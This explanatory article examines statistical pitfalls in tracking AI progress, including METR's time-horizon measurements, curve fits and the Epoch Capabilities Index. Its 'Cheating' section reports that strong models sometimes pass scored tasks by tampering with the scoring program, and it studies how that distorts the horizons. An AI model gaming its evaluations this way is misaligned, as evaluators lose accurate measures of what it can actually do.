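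Many trend lines include only the models that set a record when they appeared, because small, cheap models are poor evidence of the technology's limits. But a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement error is favourable, so the chosen points are too high on average. This bias grows with the number of contenders. If two equally good models compete and σ is 0.5, the higher score overstates their ability by 0.28 doublings on average. With ten models, it overstates it by 0.77. An increase from two to ten competitors could therefore add about half a doubling to the end of the record, three times the largest gap between the example curve and its best-fitting straight line. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing each developer's flagship model before they test it.

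The calculation also assumed that the date of the single speed-up was known. Analysts usually choose the date from the same data they use to test for a speed-up, and the best of many possible dates will often look impressive by chance. Ho and colleagues measured this effect with simulated data. They fitted two lines joined at whatever date worked best, and counted an acceleration when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio. When they simulated steady progress, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period. Their simulations used dozens of models a year. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them.

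*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, is a recent example of such a search. It tried a break at each model's release date that left at least three models on either side. It chose December 2025, the date with the largest F-statistic, which measures how much two separate lines improve on one. Models in the middle of the record lay below the single line and those at both ends lay above it. Slow growth followed by fast growth would produce this pattern, but so would a smooth upward curve. The fit also included only frontier models.

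A search of this kind needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen beforehand. The speed-up in the calculation is 2.2 standard errors, which only just passes the ordinary threshold and would probably fail a stricter one.

Choosing between whole curves raises a similar difficulty. Ge and colleagues had so few models that they judged each rival curve by its fit to the data used to construct it, which tends to favour flexible curves. Forecasters can avoid both problems by publishing the formula and any break date, then testing them only on models that appear afterwards.

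## Measurement error in METR's record of task lengths

The calculations above assumed random errors of about one doubling in either direction. METR's errors are larger than that for the newest models, and several probably push in the same direction. Such errors could make a straight trend appear to curve upward or a curved trend appear straighter.

### How METR turns attempts into a trend

METR times people doing the tasks, usually in about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

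Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits the logistic curve to the results. For every model it finds the values of h and β that make this total as large as possible:

total = sum over tasks of w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and p is the share the curve predicts. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The fitted h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers:

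80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. Before this step, METR fits each model separately and doesn't use release dates, so the earlier fits don't force the points onto a line.

To get a 95% interval, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval reflects chance in which tasks are in the collection, but not errors in the human times or in the choice of a logistic curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%.

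Repeated attempts also add less information than independent ones would. If they were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The Berkeley statisticians found that this happened in 83%.

### Too few hard tasks

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's note on the limits of the method that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for that estimate ran from 5 hours to 66.

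If task lengths double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Its lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5 three months earlier, while its upper end is nearly four doublings above that estimate. Some of the error is common to both models and cancels when they are compared. Even so, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artifact.

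The intervals are so wide because METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only by using tasks that the model fails. None of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 collection is longer than 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours, a range of 1.3 doublings.

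Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached the upper edge of the measurable range, at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). That score is more useful as a lower limit than as an estimate. If later models are much better, their scores will cluster near the same edge, and the trend will seem to flatten even if progress is accelerating.

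Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the arbitrary 50% level, and that plenty of room remained if METR required 80% or 95% success. Requiring a higher success rate would keep the horizon within the range of the tasks but wouldn't supply the missing data. Kwa explains that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because two fitted numbers determine the whole curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

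### Misjudged long tasks

METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa and his colleague Tom Cunningham point to different consequences of this, and both can be right.

Kwa's point concerns the long-run slope. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times are correct for the shortest tasks but too long by a factor that grows steadily to two for the longest, the true range is 12.3 doublings. A measured doubling time of seven months should then be about seven and a half. That error hardly matters to a forecaster extending a straight line.

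Cunningham's concern was the acceleration in 2025, which depends on a much shorter part of the scale. Suppose METR's times are correct up to four hours and twice too long beyond that. GPT-5's horizon of about 3.5 hours, from August 2025, would stay roughly where it is. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6, six months later, would fall to about 6. The table shows how this changes the doubling time between two pairs of models. (It assumes that halving the task times halves the horizon, which is only approximately true.)

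| Period | Doubling time as recorded | Doubling time after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 (7 years) | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 (6 months) | 3.4 months | 7.7 months |

The correction barely changes the seven-year pace, but it removes the recent speed-up entirely. A test for superexponential growth depends on the difference between the recent pace and the older one.

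Noise in METR's task lengths gives some reason to expect an error in this direction. In its note on statistical methods, METR compared repeated timings of the same task, and compared experts' estimates with actual times. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the highest ones are usually too high. A task listed at 24 hours is probably a shorter task that METR overestimated, because the collection contains far more short tasks than long ones.

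METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours under the standard method to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so noise of this kind would make a straight trend appear to curve upward at its recent end. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase.

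Other errors in the human times could hide an acceleration. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, they would probably need more than six hours to finish it, but METR's average leaves the attempt out. People fail more often on long tasks, so this may understate the lengths of long tasks most. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The recorded task lengths also depend on whom METR timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If every timed person were unusually fast, all the horizons would be too short by a similar factor, but the trend would keep its shape. If METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, the shape would change because the recorded times would rise too slowly with difficulty, and so would the horizons of the best models. ErnestScribbler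 asked METR for the data needed to test for this.

In every variation ErnestScribbler tested, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This supports Kwa's claim about the slope but is much weaker evidence about curvature, since an error confined to the newest models can bend the end of a line without changing its average slope much.

### The choice of curve and tasks

In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its horizon calculation. The fitting procedure included a penalty on β², which made every success curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. For weak models, the penalty tends to shorten the 50% horizon instead. The correction on 3 March cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 14.5 hours to 12, which is about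 one month of progress at a four-month doubling time.

Another weakness of the logistic curve is that it predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, which models occasionally fail. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success, one failure reduces the fit as much as ten failures on tasks with a 50% chance. The fitting procedure avoids these large penalties by making the whole curve shallower, which again lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model.

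METR showed this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The fit that used the same β for every model best predicted results on unseen task families. The table shows how far this change and others could move recent 50% horizons, in percentages and in doublings.

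| Change to METR's method | Effect on recent 50% horizons | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the March 2026 mistake | up to 20% lower | up to 0.3 |
| Using another reasonable success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 0.6 |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6 only) | 40% lower | 0.7 |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | about 0.2 |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | about 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | about 0.5, possibly 0–1.3 |

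These effects overlap, so they can't be added up. When METR both left out the public tasks and corrected for noise, the standard curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published value. METR stresses that the reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its very wide intervals, and it considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the intervals represent random error in either direction, while most of these changes lower the newest models' horizons.

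A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of public research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

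Changing the set of tasks can also move estimates of the recent pace and the longer trend in opposite directions. The January 2026 collection made progress since 2023 look faster. But METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, while its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%. As a result, the growth in the horizon between these two models, which were released less than four months apart, fell from 1.1 doublings on the old tasks to 0.6 on the new ones. The old collection therefore gave much stronger support for a recent acceleration.

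### The oldest models

The early part of the record depends on the 66 single-step tasks. Kwa concedes that these are worse than some easy tests outside software, and that the error bars would be extremely wide without them. He considers this acceptable because the slope of the trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds.

His defence works for the slope, but a test for curvature compares the early pace with the later one. Half a second and three seconds are 2.6 doublings apart. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was about 3.5 minutes. If GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds, the horizon doubled every 5.6 months between the two models; if it was 3 seconds, it doubled every 8 months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 it doubled about every 4.5 months. The speed-up after GPT-4 could therefore look mild or large, depending on a single measurement from 2019.

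The type of task also changes over the record. GPT-2's horizon comes from picking an answer in a few seconds, while the newest models' horizons come from writing and debugging programs with software tools. An error in how METR compares these two types of task could add a bend to the trend where the tasks change.

Errors in the middle of the record change its apparent curvature, just as errors at the ends do. The Berkeley statisticians found that their improved method changed the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so small differences in ability in that range produce large differences in the horizon.

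### Cheating

METR's software scores each attempt automatically, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that later in 2026 the strongest models began cheating on the test, which made clean comparisons harder. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended on which of three scoring rules METR applied.

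A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly in 45, fails in 35 and cheats in 20. The calculation uses a β of 0.6, close to the slope implied by Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% | 11 hours |
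| Leave them out | 56% | 24 hours |
| Count them as successes | 65% | 45 hours |

The highest value is four times the lowest. The difference is this large because the success curve is shallow, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have completed the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out is only fair if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, and a model may well cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise finish. If newer models also cheat more often than older ones, the choice of rule will mostly affect the most recent part of the record, and could create or remove an upward curve there.

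### The November 2026 update

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's saturated collection of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other new models can do work that would take a person about a working week. The horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The old collection stopped at 30 hours, well short of a working week, so the update removes the most obvious reason for the trend to flatten.

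The new range depends more on judgement about how long the work takes. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original collection. If the new estimates are no better than the old ones, about a fifth will be wrong by more than a factor of four, which is two doublings, or seven months of progress at the reported pace. Independent errors partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not, and it would affect the results only of models good enough to attempt them.

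Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Lee calculated that METR, which pays programmers at least $50 an hour, would spend at least $8,000 on one attempt at a 160-hour task and $32,000 on its usual four. He also doubted that METR could find experienced programmers willing to do it, because many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

Even with accurate times, the longer scale might not be comparable with the old one. The Berkeley statisticians warned in October that there is no reason to assume difficulty for AI will keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. If it rises more slowly, the trend would curve upward even without a real acceleration, while a faster rise could hide one. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which would show either pattern.

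It is also unclear what a very long time horizon means. Kwa points out that METR's existing tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that a model can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do a person's whole job alone. These interpretations would lead to different sets of tasks, and so possibly to different trends.

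Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that depends on judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. He says OpenAI's internal data support this criticism.

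This selection could affect the shape of the trend as well as its level. Kwa notes that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, and that they do so extensively. If they put more effort into such training each year, horizons on METR's tasks could grow superexponentially while abilities that are harder to grade improve at a steady pace. Tests of judgement could eventually help distinguish these two trends, but only once models do well enough on them for their scores to show a trend.

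## What happens when rival curves are fitted to METR's record

METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which assumes a constant doubling time. Other analysts have tried quadratics, power laws, hyperbolas and S-curves on the same few dozen models. Most of these curves pass close to the measured horizons and differ mainly in their forecasts.

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while linear and hyperbolic growth fitted poorly. They avoided formulas with more adjustable numbers because they had only twelve frontier models. The exponential's close fit is weaker evidence of a constant doubling time than it sounds, because an exponential also explains 98% of the variation in the earlier invented example, where the doubling time drops from seven months to four halfway through.

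### Straight lines over different periods

A simple way to look for acceleration is to fit a separate line to the more recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods on both the old and new task collections. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
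| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The doubling times in each column get shorter as the starting date gets later. A doubling time that keeps falling would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up, because each period contains the later ones. The line since 2019 averages slow early years with fast recent ones, and a later starting date removes more of the slow years.

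Suppose models appear at even intervals from 2019 to the end of 2025. In one hypothetical trend, the horizon doubles every 8 months until the end of 2023 and every 4 months afterwards. In another, the doubling time falls smoothly from 15 months to 3.75. The table shows the doubling times, in months, that an analyst would get by fitting straight lines.

| Models released | Single speed-up | Smooth curve |
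|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Since 2023 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Since 2024 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Since 2025 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The two trends have very different futures, but their doubling times never differ by more than 0.7 months.

The first report of a speed-up relied on very few models. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had data on six models from 2024 and early 2025, and later added o3 as a seventh. In earlier exploratory work with nine models from 2023 and 2024, they had found a doubling time of about six months, which fell to about three with only the 2024 models. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust. Even with o3 included, the doubling time was 172 days for models since 2023 and 207 days for the whole record, a difference within the margin of error. They recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

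The January 2026 estimates are somewhat stronger, with eleven record-setting models since 2023. METR gives no interval for the 88.6-day doubling time. If nine of those models date from 2024 or later, and each is typically off by half a doubling, a rough calculation gives a range of 75 to 110 days.

The trend is clearer in periods that don't overlap. Between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every 7.3 months. It then barely grew for eight months, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version on the new tasks. Over the next two years, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 3.8 months.

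Neither a smooth curve nor a single speed-up includes a pause like this. The pause could easily be an error, since METR's interval for each GPT-4 version runs from about 1.6 to 7 minutes, and on the old tasks the horizon grew by about two thirds of a doubling over the same eight months. But a low point in late 2023 makes any line that starts there steeper.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, examines whether progress sped up further within the recent period. It gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and three months for those from 2025 alone. But METR's own figure for models since 2024 is 2.9 months. It differs from the post's four-month figure, which covers nearly the same models, by as much as the acceleration the post reports.

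The post's author expected the fast pace to be temporary. AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and could continue doing so only until it used a large share of their computing power. The author's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Figures reported in November 2026 did not yet show a slowdown, with the horizon still doubling about every 3.6 months.

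Some commenters saw signs of a slowdown in the 80% horizons. These seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, and return to their earlier slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was on the line through those of o3 and OpenAI's later GPT-5.2, although its 50% horizon had jumped. The gap between its two horizons may come partly from METR's method, since most reasonable alternatives in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lower recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones.

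Later models provide a check on the January lines. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. From then on, a doubling time of 131 days would bring the horizon to about 24 hours by September 2026, and a doubling time of 89 days would bring it to about 49 hours. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, roughly one working week or 40 hours, lies between the two. A constant doubling time can therefore explain the latest result, but so can a superexponential trend. If the first doubling took 110 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 38 hours by the same date.

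The figures from earlier in 2026 are no more decisive. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, whose chart runs to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Both are only slightly shorter than in January, but METR had corrected its newest horizons downward in March.

### A Bayesian comparison of four curves

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, is the most thorough comparison of rival curves. It estimates the horizons and the trend together, whereas METR estimates them in separate steps. Designers of school exams have used the post's method since the 1960s.

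Examiners can't compare students fairly by percentage scores if some students had harder questions. Item response theory solves this by estimating how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. For AI models and tasks, the formula is:

p(success) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

In the reanalysis, each task has its own slope, a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. In METR's method, each model has its own slope, and the logarithm of human time fully determines a task's difficulty. In the reanalysis, difficulty rises with that logarithm on average, but a task can be easier or harder than its length suggests. The author found that a sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI as an average task 22 times longer.

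A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, the prior, and uses the data to turn it into an updated range, the posterior. Here the author assumed that ability follows one of four curves over time:

- linear, in which ability rises at a constant rate
- quadratic, with an added squared term
- power-law, in which ability rises with time raised to an adjustable exponent
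- saturating, an S-curve with a ceiling on ability

Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, so a straight line for ability means the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. The quadratic makes the horizon grow superexponentially. The power law does the same if its exponent is above 1, but gives slower than exponential growth if the exponent is below 1. The saturating curve describes ability rather than hours, so the horizon can bend upward on a logarithmic plot before it flattens.

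All four curves fitted about equally well. The author scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit one at a time, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The curves' predicted success rates were also almost equally accurate. Leaving out one result at a time tests whether a curve can fill gaps in the existing record, which is easier than predicting how future models will perform.

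The forecasts were much further apart. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with the average date first and the 95% range in brackets. (The author takes 125 years as the requirement for an automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.)

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
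| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon. The true ranges should be wider, because the author treated the human times as exact.

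Some results lean towards superexponential growth. The power law's estimated exponent was above 1, and the author concluded that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth, at least with this formula. The power law also comes first in the author's list of scores, with the straight line last.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so any estimate of the date would just reflect the author's starting assumption.

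None of the four curves represents a single speed-up. The author wanted to try two straight lines joined around the release of OpenAI's o1, and thought this looked better than one line on METR's original graphs. But the files for the new task collection did not go back far enough. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a single speed-up from continuing acceleration.

The slight preference for curves that bend upward also depends heavily on the newest model. In the earlier example of fourteen models over two years, the curvature c was 0.25. Lowering the last model's horizon by 0.7 doublings cuts the estimate of c by about 0.3, which would remove the upward bend. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by that much when METR leaves out its public tasks.

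### Replies from METR's researchers

Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR had data back to 2019. He guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be a straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential. The author then added all the older models. The scores now differed by at most about 3 points, but the models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) put a visible kink in the data that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The author again did not fit two joined lines, this time because the calculations took too long.

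Most of the discussion was about the post's other claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. The author distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. A "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks, easy and hard. The marginal horizon is shorter because a hard task can lower an 80% success rate much more than an easy one can raise it.

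Kwa replied that METR's method measures something closer to the marginal horizon, since its success curve already includes every task of a given length. He read the post as giving Opus 4.5 a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The author withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's figure corresponds to either.

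Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is right, but his own Bayesian model gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had mixed up two kinds of error. If nobody had timed a task, a poor guess at its length would make the task look unusually hard or easy for AI.

The factor-of-22 disagreement about Opus 4.5 concerns the level of the trend much more than its shape. The author says the choice of definition moves forecasts by no more than about a year, but the post's tables show a larger effect for the linear curve. The date when that curve reaches a 125-year horizon at 80% success moves by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. The quadratic curve's date moves by 10 months.

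### A hyperbolic fit and its correction

After METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* argued that the horizons were heading for infinity. Its author was drawing on condensed matter physics, where some quantities grow without limit near a critical point. The post fitted the hyperbolic formula H = C(T − t)^−q and reported that even with q = 1, the ordinary hyperbola, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. The end date T depended on q:

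| q | End date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The author considered values of q above 3 implausible and noticed that the date for q = 3 is almost the same as von Foerster's. The dates for all values of q up to 3 have now passed without horizons becoming infinite.

The comparison had already failed for another reason. A commenter called gjm found that the post had fitted the two curves by different rules. It chose the hyperbola to minimise errors in the horizon itself, and the exponential to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm. It then judged both by the first measure, which favoured the hyperbola. gjm fitted an exponential by the same procedure as the hyperbola and got a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author checked, agreed completely and added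 a correction at the top of the post.

The original results already contained a hint of the problem. The fit kept improving as q increased, and a hyperbola with a very large q is almost an exponential. If the end date moves away in step with q, so that T = t₀ + q/b, the formula becomes

H = (1 − b(t − t₀)/q)^−q

and this approaches e^(b(t − t₀)) as q grows. A steady improvement with larger q is what one would expect if the exponential fits best.

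Fitting in hours rather than logarithms also gives almost no weight to the early record. Overestimating GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% is an error of 14 minutes, while overestimating GPT-2's 2 seconds a hundredfold is an error of just over 3 minutes. gjm's exponential doubles every 4.5 months, much faster than METR's seven, because the newest models largely determine it. With logarithms, an error of one doubling counts equally at any date, so they are better for a test that compares the early pace with the later one.

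The correction doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth. In the later post on human-relative horizons, hyperbolic and exponential curves fit METR's own measure almost equally well.

### An S-curve whose ceiling has been passed

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to fifteen leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, months before they published in February 2026. They presented this as a reply to METR, which they said had put the inflection point far in the future. The current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper claims only that nobody can yet predict when, or whether, a plateau will come.

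The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the hyperbolic one. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. The errors are calculated on the horizons, which favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the estimated inflection date in early June 2025 implies a rough ceiling. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore be near 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. This seemed reasonable at the end of the fitted data, where the horizon had grown by only a third of a doubling between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

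Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, well above the ceiling. But METR's interval for it starts at 110 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out the curve. Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of 12 hours on the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on these tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at a little over five hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 also starts at about five hours, and the harshest combination of corrections lowers its estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, so a determined defender could still have kept the S-curve in February 2026.

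Later models have far exceeded the S-curve's adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, three times the ceiling, and the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is nearly eight times the ceiling. Some of the tasks behind the Astra figure are new, but they would have to inflate it by a factor of about eight for the true value to be under five hours. This S-curve has failed, but an analyst could fit another one with a higher ceiling to the longer record, and the same problem would arise again.

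Ge and colleagues' more elaborate formula, which separates basic language ability from reasoning, is harder to test. It puts the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The rapid growth reported in November 2026 is evidence against this forecast, although a few months is a short time to detect a plateau.

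The forecast also seems to have been too low before the two curves separated. If the seven-month trend continues from GPT-5's 138 minutes, it reaches about 7 hours by July 2026, or 11 hours after adjusting for the new tasks. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours five months earlier. The S-curve's failure therefore doesn't support METR's original doubling time. Progress has been faster than either implied, as expected if there was a single speed-up around 2024.

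### Curves fitted to counts of AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) used a much longer record, from 1950 to 2023. They modeled AI development as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of technology, each with three adjustable numbers. They found that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024, and expected deep learning to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a new breakthrough follows.

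Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems. They checked the result using the numbers of AI papers on a preprint server, transistors in new graphics chips, and internet users. None of these measures what AI systems can do. Cumulative totals are also smooth because each year's total includes all the previous years' counts, so a curve can fit them closely without revealing much about the process behind them.

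These data can show when companies and universities produced more systems, but the number of systems could level off even as the systems improved faster and faster. GPT-2 and GPT-5 would each count as one system, although their time horizons are about twelve doublings apart.

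## Indices that combine many benchmarks

METR's record mostly measures software work. An index that combines many benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming gives a partly separate check on whether progress keeps speeding up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025.

### How overlapping tests share one scale

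The method adapts item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope is steep when all its questions are about equally hard. As in METR's method, the fit does not use release dates.

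An invented example with three models, released a year apart, shows how two tests can share a scale.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 18% |
| Second | 88% | 38% |
| Third | not taken | 73% |

Giving the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 sets the scale's zero and unit. The first model scored 50% on that test, so its ability is 0. The second scored 88%, which is σ(2), so its ability is 2.

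Their scores on the new test determine its slope and difficulty. A score of 18% means the number inside σ is about −1.5, and 38% means it is about −0.5. That number rises by 1 while ability rises by 2, so the slope is 0.5. The second model's ability of 2 is therefore 1 unit below the new test's difficulty, which must be 3. The third model's score of 73% puts its ability 2 units above that difficulty, at 5, although it never took the old test.

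Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a computer to find the values that best fit all of them. They used WinoGrande, an old reading test, to set the scale's zero and unit. The ECI now uses a Bayesian version of the method, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

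### What can distort the scale

The three models' abilities are 0, 2 and 5, so progress seems to speed up in the second year. If the first model had scored 12% on the new test instead of 18%, the new test's slope would be about 0.75 and the third model's ability about 4, so progress would look steady. When few models link two tests, a small error in an old model's score can create or remove an apparent acceleration among the newest ones.

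The early years have the least overlap. Ho and colleagues started their main analysis in 2023 because they had data on only a handful of earlier models. When they added those models, their estimate of the average rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year (from about 13 to 10 ECI points). The standard ECI also leaves out models from before 2023, so it covers less than four years.

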